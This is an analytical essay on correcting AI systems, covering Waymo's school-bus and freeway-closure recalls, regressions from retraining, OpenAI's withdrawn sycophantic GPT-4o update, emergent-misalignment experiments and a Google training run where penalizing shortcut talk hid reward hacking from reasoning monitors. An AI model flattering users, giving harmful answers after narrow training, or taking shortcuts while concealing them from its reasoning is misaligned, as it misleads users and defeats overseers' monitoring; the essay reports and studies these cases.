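Somebody first has to notice the fault and report it. The report may come from a passenger, the police, a camera on a bus or the car's own recordings, though a large fleet makes far more recordings than anyone can watch. Waymo told NHTSA that the first incident it could trace to the fault happened on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove past it. Nobody ticketed the car, but Waymo's own monitoring picked up the incident, and engineers only later worked out the cause.

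Engineers then try to reproduce the fault, often by replaying the car's recordings in a simulator. Unless they can make the fault happen on demand, they can't easily tell whether a change has removed it. But once the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, the recorded traffic is no longer realistic, because the other drivers were reacting to the real car. Engineers then have to model how those drivers would have reacted, and the model may be wrong.

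Diagnosis can be the hardest part of fixing a fault. When Waymo's cars drove past school buses with flashing lights, its engineers traced the fault to a feature that makes the cars get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The feature hadn't caused this behaviour until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way. Anyone watching a video of this would suspect that the car had failed to detect the flashing lights, but training the cars on thousands more pictures of them would not have helped. A diagnosis can also be correct but incomplete, if several faults produce the same visible behaviour.

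Once engineers know the cause of a fault, they can write a rule, collect new training examples, or do both. A rule such as "never move while a school bus has its stop arm out" is quick to write, but it covers only the situations its author thought of. This one would fail when a police officer waves the car past the bus. Examples can cover more variety, but driving recordings contain few rare situations. Retraining can also teach the model the wrong lesson. If most of the examples show one make of bus in daylight, the model may learn to wait only for that make in daylight.

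Validating a fix for a rare fault takes a lot of testing. If a car wrongly passes a fraction *p* of the stopped buses it meets, its chance of getting through *n* test encounters without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a car that fails 1 time in 100, the chance of 300 clean encounters is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So 300 clean encounters are reasonable evidence that the car fails less often than 1 time in 100, but not that it fails much less often than that. Showing that it fails less than 1 time in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean encounters. The test encounters also have to resemble the ones on the street, and testers mostly build their tests from failures they already know about.

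Companies often roll an update out to a few cars at a time to limit the damage from a bad version. The fleet then runs two versions for a while, and anyone counting incidents needs to know which version each car had. The company then has to monitor the fleet, which is slow when the fault is rare. A fleet that has been passing school buses 1.5 times a week on average will go a fortnight without passing one about one time in twenty by chance alone. If the fault comes back, engineers have to start again, probably with a harder problem, because they have already dealt with the part they understood.

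### School buses in Austin

Austin's school district was unusually well placed to check Waymo's fix. It had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and had been ticketing drivers since.

On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove past a stopped bus. Waymo's engineers were already analysing a rise in such incidents. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo started installing it on 5 November and wrote to the Austin district that day to say updates were in place.

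Austin ISD's lawyers replied on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They reported 19 passes since the school year began, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, NHTSA asked Waymo in Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had stopped operating during those hours, had a fix and would file a recall.

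Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to stop operating its cars. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company refused because it believed the software update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

The five passes after the letter are weaker evidence against the fix than they look. Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November, so the letter was premature at best, and some of the five cars may still have been running the old software. The passes on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January are stronger evidence, because every affected car had the update by then. The recall Waymo filed on 10 December was the legal record of that update and added no new software, so "a November update and a December recall" refers to one repair, not two.

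In early December Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport services, tried to help by lending Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars, and for four hours the district's staff did whatever the company asked. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that there were "another two or three violations" after that. Waymo would have had only days to retrain, validate and install anything based on the data, so these violations don't show that the data were useless. But four hours in a car park can teach a system more about what different buses' lights look like than about how traffic and children behave around them.

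By mid-January the district had counted 24 passes. The pass on 12 January is the best documented, thanks to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 7:55 in the morning, an empty Waymo car came towards a bus that was picking up students on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car went past. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, followed by the car behind it.

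Software that made the car disregard whether it was blocking the bus would not have prevented this pass, because the car had stopped and was waiting for advice, and a person made the mistake. Waymo might prevent another one by training its assistants better, giving them a clearer picture, or making the car wait whenever it detects a stop arm, regardless of the assistant's answer. The company could copy a new rule to every car but would have to train its assistants one at a time, so even a driverless fleet may depend partly on the slower process of correcting people.

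The November diagnosis probably left out other causes too. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault it had found, which leaves at least seven of the district's 19 passes unaccounted for. Hafezizadeh also said that some cars hadn't stopped at all, which is hard to explain by a fault that makes a waiting car set off too soon. The same release included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so Waymo's engineers may have known there was more than one problem.

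The case was still open in late 2026. On 6 November, NHTSA closed its first investigation and replaced it with a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 cars. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after 17 November 2025, but the agency kept the totals confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. A recall query isn't a finding that the fix failed, but NHTSA could still ask for another recall.

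It seems clear that the update did not eliminate the behaviour, but whether it reduced the behaviour is much harder to tell. A majority of the violations came after the fix, but the significance of that depends on how long NHTSA counted for. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, while the period afterwards could be several times as long. The cars might have passed buses less often after the update and still have collected most of their violations then. Waymo's eight months without a citation may also overstate the improvement, because they include the summer holidays and a citation requires a camera or a police officer.

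### Did ticketed drivers learn faster?

The district believed human drivers were doing better. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, conceded that Waymo's 24 violations were a small part of the more than 7,000 the district had issued. But he said that about 98 percent of the people ticketed in the first semester had not received a second ticket. Taken at face value, this seriously undermines the claim that machines are easier to correct.

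The figure can't show that by itself, because one driver meets very few stopped buses. Suppose a driver meets 20 in a semester and wrongly passes 1 in 1,000. The chance of wrongly passing at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 percent. So about 98 percent of such drivers would avoid a second ticket even if the first one didn't change how they drove. A fleet that drove the same way but met 10,000 stopped buses would wrongly pass about ten of them.

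However, people who get tickets are probably worse than average. If they pass 1 bus in 50, about a third of them should pass another within 20 encounters, so a repeat rate of only 2 percent would be strong evidence that the fine had changed their behaviour. The district hasn't said how often ticketed drivers meet buses or how many they passed before, so we can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth. It also counted only one semester, so someone ticketed in December had just a few school days left to offend again.

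The contrast also depends largely on whether offenders are counted by registered owner or by car. Waymo is a single offender with 24 violations when counted by owner, but those violations could have come from 24 different cars, in which case none of its cars would be a repeat offender either. Counting by car would still be a poor defence of Waymo, because its cars share their software.

The total number of violations might be better evidence that people learned, but it's uncertain whether the total fell. Hafezizadeh said the district used to see 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year, and that the number fell to a little over 7,000 after the cameras arrived, partly because there were fewer repeat offenders. That would be a drop of roughly 30 to 40 percent. But Pickford's 7,000 seems to cover only August to January, and if it does, the yearly total may not have fallen. It also isn't clear how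 the district counted violations before it had cameras on every bus.

Comparing Waymo's 24 passes with the 7,000 total violations also doesn't show whether its cars were worse than other drivers, because that depends on how often they encountered stopped buses. Waymo's cars committed about 1 in 290 of the violations. If they also made up 1 in 290 of the encounters, their violation rate was the same as everyone else's. If they made up 1 in 1,000, their rate was more than three times as high, and if they made up 1 in 100, it was about a third as high. Counting violations per vehicle doesn't solve the problem, because a robotaxi drives for much of the day while a private car is mostly parked, so a robotaxi that was just as careful at each bus would still collect more violations. Counting them per mile is fairer but still imperfect, because school buses run only at certain hours and on certain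 streets.

The fair measure is the number of illegal passes per stopped school bus that a car could have passed, calculated separately before and after the fix. A car stuck behind another waiting car doesn't count, because it couldn't have passed the bus. Waymo could presumably calculate this rate from its recordings. Before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. The company told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" but gave no figures. Nobody appears to have published a rate per encounter for Waymo's cars, before or after the update.

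Weekly counts are available, though they are a poor substitute. The district's total rose by five, from 19 to 24, between 20 November and mid-January. School holidays took up about three weeks of that period, so the rate was roughly one pass per school week, compared with 1.5 before. If the update had changed nothing, we would expect seven or eight passes over the period, but there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer. The counts are therefore consistent with either a moderate improvement or no improvement.

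### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

Waymo handled a fault on freeways differently in 2026, restricting its cars while it worked on a repair. The company told NHTSA in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that six cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it could find and address the root causes.

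It said the cars had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. On 8 June the company's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 cars. New software began to reach them on 16 June, freeway driving started to resume on 25 June, and all the cars had the update by 29 June.

The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones and gave the zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be in one. Besides updating the software, Waymo improved its tracking of planned closures and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered a zone. Some of these measures limit the danger once a car is in a zone, so Waymo apparently didn't expect the new software to keep every car out.

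*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that workers had marked off with cones. The next day, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to try to get around police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock.

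California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo halted freeway trips in the rest of the country the following week, and on 19 November it filed a recall for all 4,488 of its driverless cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) notes that none of the incidents in closed lanes led to a reported collision or injury, and that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

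Waymo doesn't seem to have explained publicly why the fault returned, beyond saying that the circumstances were unusual. June's software may have dealt with the construction zones in the incidents Waymo had studied, but not with the many other ways a lane can be closed. The November recall fits this explanation because it covers closed lanes in general, not just construction zones. But at least three of the new incidents involved cones and construction, much like those in May. Alternatively, a later update may have undone part of the repair. New hardware probably isn't the whole explanation. The November recall added Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall had not covered, but Wilkins reports that the incidents also involved fifth-generation cars.

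On the day it filed the freeway recall, Waymo filed another for the same 4,488 cars, which had sometimes failed to stay stopped for police directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision that happened after something briefly blocked a car's view of the officer whose directions it was obeying. Waymo had already finished updating the cars for this fault on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed. A recall can mark either the end of a repair or an early stage of one, so the number of recalls is a poor guide to how correctable a system is.

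### Withdrawing a capability and repairing it

When Waymo took its cars off the freeways, it withdrew a capability rather than repairing it. NHTSA's recall system uses the word "remedy" for both, which makes the distinction easy to miss. For the November freeway recall, the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. In another recall in 2026, over flooded roads, NHTSA recorded that Waymo had updated its maps and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather in every affected car by 20 April, while the permanent remedy was still in development.

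| Fault | Withdrawal | Repair | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | None. Waymo declined to stop at school hours. | In all cars 56 days after the first known incident | More passes in December and January |
| Freeway construction zones, May 2026 | The day after the Bay Area incidents | In all cars 42 days after those incidents | Eight incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November |
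| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | California's ban, then a nationwide halt the following week | An update on 6 November, then three more incidents. No full remedy by the end of the month. | Cars still off freeways |

Withdrawal is fast because it skips most of the steps. Engineers can keep the cars off freeways without knowing why they enter closed lanes. They don't need new training examples, and validation is simple, because a car that never joins a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. Nobody can do this with people. A court can suspend one driver's licence, but no authority could get every driver who misreads construction cones off freeways by the next morning.

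But a fix is fast only once somebody decides to make it. Waymo restricted its cars within a day in May, but in the autumn they kept using freeways through eight incidents in five weeks, and the general halt came only after a regulator stepped in. The company has a reason to hesitate, since every restriction loses it passengers. Restrictions can also endanger other people if those passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often.

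Some capabilities are also much easier than others to separate from the rest. A taxi that can't use freeways can still do most of its work on ordinary streets. But school buses stop on those streets, so the only sure way to keep Waymo's cars from passing them was to take the cars off the road while the buses were running. By the district's timetable, that meant more than eight hours of every school day. This makes Waymo's refusal easier to understand but doesn't make it right, particularly as the company hadn't published the numbers needed to tell whether its update worked.

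The premise that AI agents are easier to correct is therefore much more secure for withdrawal than for repair. A developer can usually stop a whole fleet from doing something dangerous quickly and with little engineering work. It is uncertain each time whether the developer can teach the fleet to do the same thing safely, and Waymo is a favourable case because it has its own cars, detailed recordings and plenty of engineers. A strict duty to correct might therefore set different deadlines for withdrawal and repair. A regulator could reasonably give a company a day to withdraw a capability that is endangering people, but a one-day deadline for repairs would probably lead to an update that nobody had tested properly.

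## How retraining can break what already worked

The school-bus fault that Waymo spent the autumn of 2025 repairing was a side effect of an earlier update. Engineers call it a *regression* when an update breaks something that worked before. A correction is also an update, so it can cause a regression, and any assessment of the correction should include what it breaks.

### Why one lesson changes other behaviour

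A learned model has no separate part for each skill. Suppose a self-driving car uses a toy model with only two weights to score whatever is in front of it, and waits if the score is above 0.5. A large stationary vehicle adds 0.3 and flashing red lights add 0.1, so a school bus with its lights flashing scores 0.4, and the car drives past.

Engineers then retrain the model on school buses until a bus scores 1. Every training example contains both features, so each training step raises both weights by the same amount. The weights end up at 0.6 and 0.4, and the car now waits for buses. But a parked delivery van, which used to score 0.3, now scores 0.6, so the car gets stuck behind it. If the engineers had included parked vans in the training, with a target score of 0, the weights would have moved towards 0 and 1 and the car would have waited only for flashing lights. In a real model, millions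 or billions of weights each affect many situations, and nobody can list in advance every situation where retraining could cause an error like the one with the van.

The stuck car is an example of unintended generalisation, where a lesson spreads to cases the engineers didn't have in mind. They can't switch generalisation off, because a car that waited only for the exact buses in its training examples would be useless. New training can also overwrite an older skill, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

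Researchers disagree about how much models forget in practice. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 language models with their earlier versions, question by question, on 12 public benchmarks. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting from the training methods developers actually use, whereas earlier research had often found severe forgetting. Larger models generally forgot less. Further training on a small set of reasoning examples caused little forgetting in models that could already follow instructions, which is encouraging for small corrections. Some apparent forgetting was a change in how models wrote their answers. For example, a model specialised for programming might answer a question about US presidents and then continue into code, which made its answer hard to extract.

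A fault and a useful skill can also depend on the same parts of a model. Language models sometimes drop a correct answer because a user disagrees, which is a form of sycophancy. In experiments for *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), researchers pruned a model, removing some of its internal parts, to make it give in less. The pruned model gave in less when users were wrong, but in nearly every condition it also became less likely to correct its own mistakes when users were right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the same trade-off. Someone who tested the pruned model only on cases where users were wrong would have called the correction a success.

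### Counting negative flips

A *negative flip* is a single case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that flip this way. Average accuracy hides it, because

new error rate = old error rate − share of cases fixed + share of cases broken

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic program is wrong in 5 percent of cases. An update fixes 2 percent of cases and breaks 1 percent, so the error rate falls to 4 percent. In a million cases, with a different patient in each, the results look like this:

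| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 940,000 | 10,000 |
| Old version wrong | 20,000 | 30,000 |

The update reduces the total number of errors by 10,000, but it also makes errors in the cases of 10,000 people whom the old version handled correctly. These new errors make up a quarter of those that remain.

If nobody could have known beforehand who those 10,000 people would be, they probably have no special complaint that the 30,000 people misdiagnosed by both versions lack. Each patient's chance of a wrong diagnosis fell from 5 to 4 percent, so any of them would have had good reason to choose the update. Keeping the old version to protect the 10,000 would have meant misdiagnosing 20,000 others. The hospital runs the program for all its patients and is equally responsible for every wrong result, so there is little difference here between harming the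 10,000 by updating the program and failing to help the 30,000.

The answer changes if the new errors fall on patients the hospital could have identified. Suppose all 10,000 were among 50,000 patients scanned on one brand of machine, and the update fixed nothing for that group. Their error rate would have risen from 5 to 25 percent, while everyone else's fell from 5 to about 2.9 percent. The overall rate is still 4 percent, but these patients could reasonably have refused the update, and the hospital could have kept the old version for their scanner.

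People may also have relied on the old behaviour. A radiologist who knows where a program tends to fail will check those places carefully and trust it elsewhere. After an update, some of what the radiologist learned is wrong, and they won't know which part unless someone measures the flips and tells them. Harmon and colleagues make a related point about knowledge, that remembering one president doesn't compensate for forgetting another.

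### Negative flips in real updates

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips in five updates to freely downloadable language models, released between late 2023 and spring 2025. They gave the old and new versions the same questions and counted how many of the old version's right answers the new one lost. Their rate is therefore a share of the cases the old version got right, rather than of all cases. (In the hospital example the two rates are almost the same, 1.05 and 1 percent, because the old program was nearly always right.)

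Each cell below gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the share of previously right answers that became wrong.

| Update | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | Mathematics problems (MATH) | Short programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1; 29.3% | +7.5; 5.2% | +2.8; 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6; 29.1% | +23.6; 20.0% | +2.2; 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8; 28.3% | +1.8; 55.2% | +9.4; 14.0% |
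| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2; 27.4% | +19.6; 6.1% | +8.5; 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2; 24.7% | +32.0; 17.7% | +15.0; 12.9% |

Almost every update raised the average score, but every update also turned a good number of right answers wrong. The multiple-choice figures overstate the damage, because a lucky guess can turn into an unlucky one without the model losing any knowledge. On a harder test with four options per question, the older Qwen 2.5 got 147 of 448 questions right. Harmon and colleagues correct for luck by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. On that assumption, about 100 of the 147 right answers were guesses, so Qwen's 41.5 percent flip rate on that test is mostly noise.

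Guessing explains much less of the losses in mathematics and programming, where a model has to produce the answer itself. But the Mistral figure for mathematics comes from a weak model that had only 449 right answers before the update. All these models are small by current standards, and each update replaced the whole model instead of repairing one fault, so a narrow correction to a strong system should break less. On grade-school arithmetic problems, where Qwen 2.5 was already right about 90 percent of the time, the move to Qwen 3 lost only 2.6 percent of Qwen 2.5's right answers.

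Flips can also be hard to predict. The old version's low confidence predicted fairly well which multiple-choice answers would flip, but it was less reliable for programs. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips in image classifiers are most likely when developers add new categories, and some occur in cases that had seemed clear-cut.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

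In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including better use of fresh data, user feedback, and the model's memory of each user. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

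The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, though asking users whether they liked the model was a particularly poor way to detect flattery. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. It finished the release on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. As with Waymo's freeway restrictions, it was much easier to take something away than to repair it. OpenAI was still working out what had gone wrong when it published its account on 2 May.

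Like many developers, the company bundles many changes into each release and tests them together, because testing a release thoroughly is expensive. But ten changes can interact in 45 pairs, and testing each change alone will not reveal any of those interactions.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praising dictators and recommending crimes. It gave harmful answers in 20 percent of its responses to eight selected questions and 6 percent of its responses to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

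When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. So the harm depended on both the code and what the examples implied about whoever was writing it. That implication is difficult for an engineer to check by reading training examples one at a time.

Others have since produced larger effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. The broad damage may spread through shared internal activity. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training shifted a model's internal activity in similar ways for the training and test prompts. The persona study identified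 a pattern of activity behind the misbehaviour that was already present before the harmful training. Blocking this pattern during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Such blocking is a promising way to prevent a side effect that engineers already know about.

These experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary corrections than they first seem, because nobody corrects a car or a diagnostic program by deliberately training it on bad examples. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, and these control models showed almost no emergent misalignment. The danger is greater when bad examples get into the training data unnoticed, or when training rewards something that only resembles good behaviour,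 as it did when OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings.

The effect may also be more fragile than the early reports suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to correct the misalignment, and the correction held even when they trained the model on risky advice again. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. The quick, durable fix had depended largely on the length of the answers, which matters for anyone who expects retraining to be easy.

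### A correction that hid the fault

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Engineers read this reasoning for signs of trouble such as *reward hacking*, where a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. One apparent remedy is to penalize reasoning that mentions shortcuts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which such a penalty had affected the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*; see also Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini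 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

If shortcuts increased at the same rate as suspicious-looking solutions, every 1,000 at the start became about 1,260 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 112 to about 459. An engineer who monitored only the reasoning would have thought shortcuts were becoming less common when they were actually increasing. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

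This is worse than an ordinary regression because it makes the fault harder for the company to find, and every later correction depends on finding it. Domingues and colleagues describe a similar risk with remedies for emergent misalignment, some of which produce models that pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues.

### What it costs to test again

Since a small change can have distant effects, a careful company has to test far more than the behaviour it meant to change. For rare and serious failures, a simple formula shows how much testing that takes. As with the school-bus tests, the chance of *n* clean trials at a failure rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean trials, set that chance to 5 percent:

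(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials with no failures, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. They call this the *rule of three*.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they do no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

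Waymo's fleet could now cover that distance in a little over 13 months if each of its 4,488 cars drove 150 miles a day. But the cars would have to run the same software throughout, and Waymo often changes its software within weeks.

Cars that had reached parity with the average human driver would usually fail this test. They would be expected to have three deaths in 275 million miles, so they would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through without any. Cars twice as safe would pass about 22 percent of the time, and cars ten times as safe about 74 percent. A single death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Companies therefore rely heavily on more common events such as minor crashes, which provide enough data sooner but may not correlate closely with deaths.

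Evidence about the old version remains useful after an update to the extent that engineers can show the update broke very little, because the new version's error rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus the negative flip rate. If a company only removes freeways from the map its cars may use, its evidence about their driving on city streets still almost entirely applies. But if it retrains the part that predicts what other road users will do, almost any behaviour could change, as Waymo found with school buses.

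Engineers still need a lot of evidence to show that an update's regressions are rare enough. Suppose earlier driving has shown that the old version causes at most 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles. An update could then add up to 0.29 deaths per 100 million miles before the cars might be worse than the benchmark of 1.09. By the rule of three, engineers would need about a billion miles of replayed driving without a newly fatal mistake to rule out a larger increase. They can save a lot of work by simulating only the moments when the two versions would act differently, but replayed traffic is least realistic at those moments.

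### Adding regressions to the Hand formula

The earlier example of a $2 million fix that prevents a $10 million loss left out regressions. Let *q* be the chance that the fix causes a new fault, and *R* the loss from that fault. The fix is then worth making if

*B* + *q* × *R* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the new fault would cost $30 million, and count one year of losses as before.

| | 10% chance of a new fault | 30% chance of a new fault |
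|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fix (*B*) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss from a new fault (*q* × *R*) | $3 million | $9 million |
| Total cost | $5 million | $11 million |
| Loss prevented (*PL*) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Is the fix worth making? | Yes | No |
| Cost per original accident prevented | $10,000 | $22,000 |

The answer changes at a chance of about 27 percent. If the fix has only the 73 percent chance of lasting success used earlier, the answer changes at about 18 percent.

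The last row weakens the argument that cheap correction justifies a stricter standard, because a correction can be cheaper for machines than for people and still not be worth making. Retraining human drivers cost $40,000 per accident prevented, so correcting the machines is cheaper even with a 30 percent chance of a new fault. Yet the company has no duty to make the fix, because its total cost of $11 million is more than the $10 million loss it would prevent.

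### Tests, staged rollouts and rollback

Companies can do a lot to lower both *q* and *R*. A regression test reruns cases that the old version handled well and flags any that the new version gets wrong. If $1 million of testing lowered the chance of a new fault from 30 to 10 percent, the total cost in the example would fall from $11 million to $6 million, and the fix would again be worth making. OpenAI responded to its failure partly by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. However, such tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

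Developers can also train for fewer flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists several methods, such as training the new model partly to imitate the old one, combining several models, and capping the negative flip rate during training. A cap of zero would be a bad rule because it would block the hospital's update, leaving 20,000 people with wrong diagnoses to protect 10,000 others.

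Developers can also keep the old version running and send it the cases where the new one seems likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tried this in three settings, sending the riskiest tenth of requests to the old model. With the better warning signal in each setting, this caught between 29 and 40 percent of the negative flips, the cases the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. But the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right, and only one setting showed a clear net gain.

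Staged rollouts also limit the damage, but they work poorly when the new fault is rare. Suppose a new fault causes $30 million in accidents a year across a fleet of 100,000 cars. At $20,000 per accident, that is 1,500 extra accidents a year. In a trial on 1,000 cars, the fault would cause about one extra accident a month, which a month-long trial might not reveal. A larger trial would reveal it sooner but put more people at risk. A trial can also miss a fault because it measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI's trial with a small number of users did.

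Rolling back to the old version limits how long the damage lasts. If the company noticed the new fault and rolled back within a month, the loss would fall from $30 million to $2.5 million. Even with a 30 percent chance of a new fault, the expected total cost would be only $2.75 million. Rolling back would also bring back the original fault, so the fix would prevent about $7 million in losses on average instead of $10 million, but it would still be well worth making. Fast rollback therefore makes riskier repairs reasonable, provided the company can tell when one has failed. It helps little with a fault like the one in Google's experiment, where the signs of trouble faded as the problem got worse.

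Retraining people has side effects too. A doctor who takes a course after missing a tumour may start calling back healthy patients for needless scans, and a driver fined for passing a school bus may brake too sharply at the next one. These effects vary from person to person, so they are less likely than a software regression to appear everywhere at once. However, a person can't be restored to an earlier version the way software can.

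It also can't measure the doctor's negative flips properly. Engineers can run two versions of a program on the same million scans and identify exactly which answers changed, but a doctor can't go back to how they were before the course and read the same scans afresh. Regressions in people may be fairly common without anyone recording them, so it is hard to say how much worse machines are in this respect.

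## The lives lost while waiting for a better system

Finding a fault, repairing it and testing the repair all take time, and people keep crashing in the meantime. The *cost of delay* is the harm that a usable system would have prevented if it had been released sooner. A strict release standard saves lives when it keeps a dangerous system off the road, but more people die if it holds back a system that is already safer than the drivers it would replace.

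### A formula for the cost of delay

For road deaths, work out the following for each year of waiting and add up the results:

lives lost = *D* × *s* × *r*

Here *D* is the number of people who die each year in crashes with human drivers, *s* is the share of driving that the system would take over, and *r* is the fraction of deaths from that driving that it would prevent.

Suppose 40,000 people die in car crashes each year and a self-driving system would take over a tenth of all driving. If those miles are as dangerous as the rest, 4,000 of the deaths happen on them. A system 20 percent safer than human drivers would save 800 people a year, so if we waited three years for one that is 80 percent safer, 2,400 people would die whom the first system would have saved.

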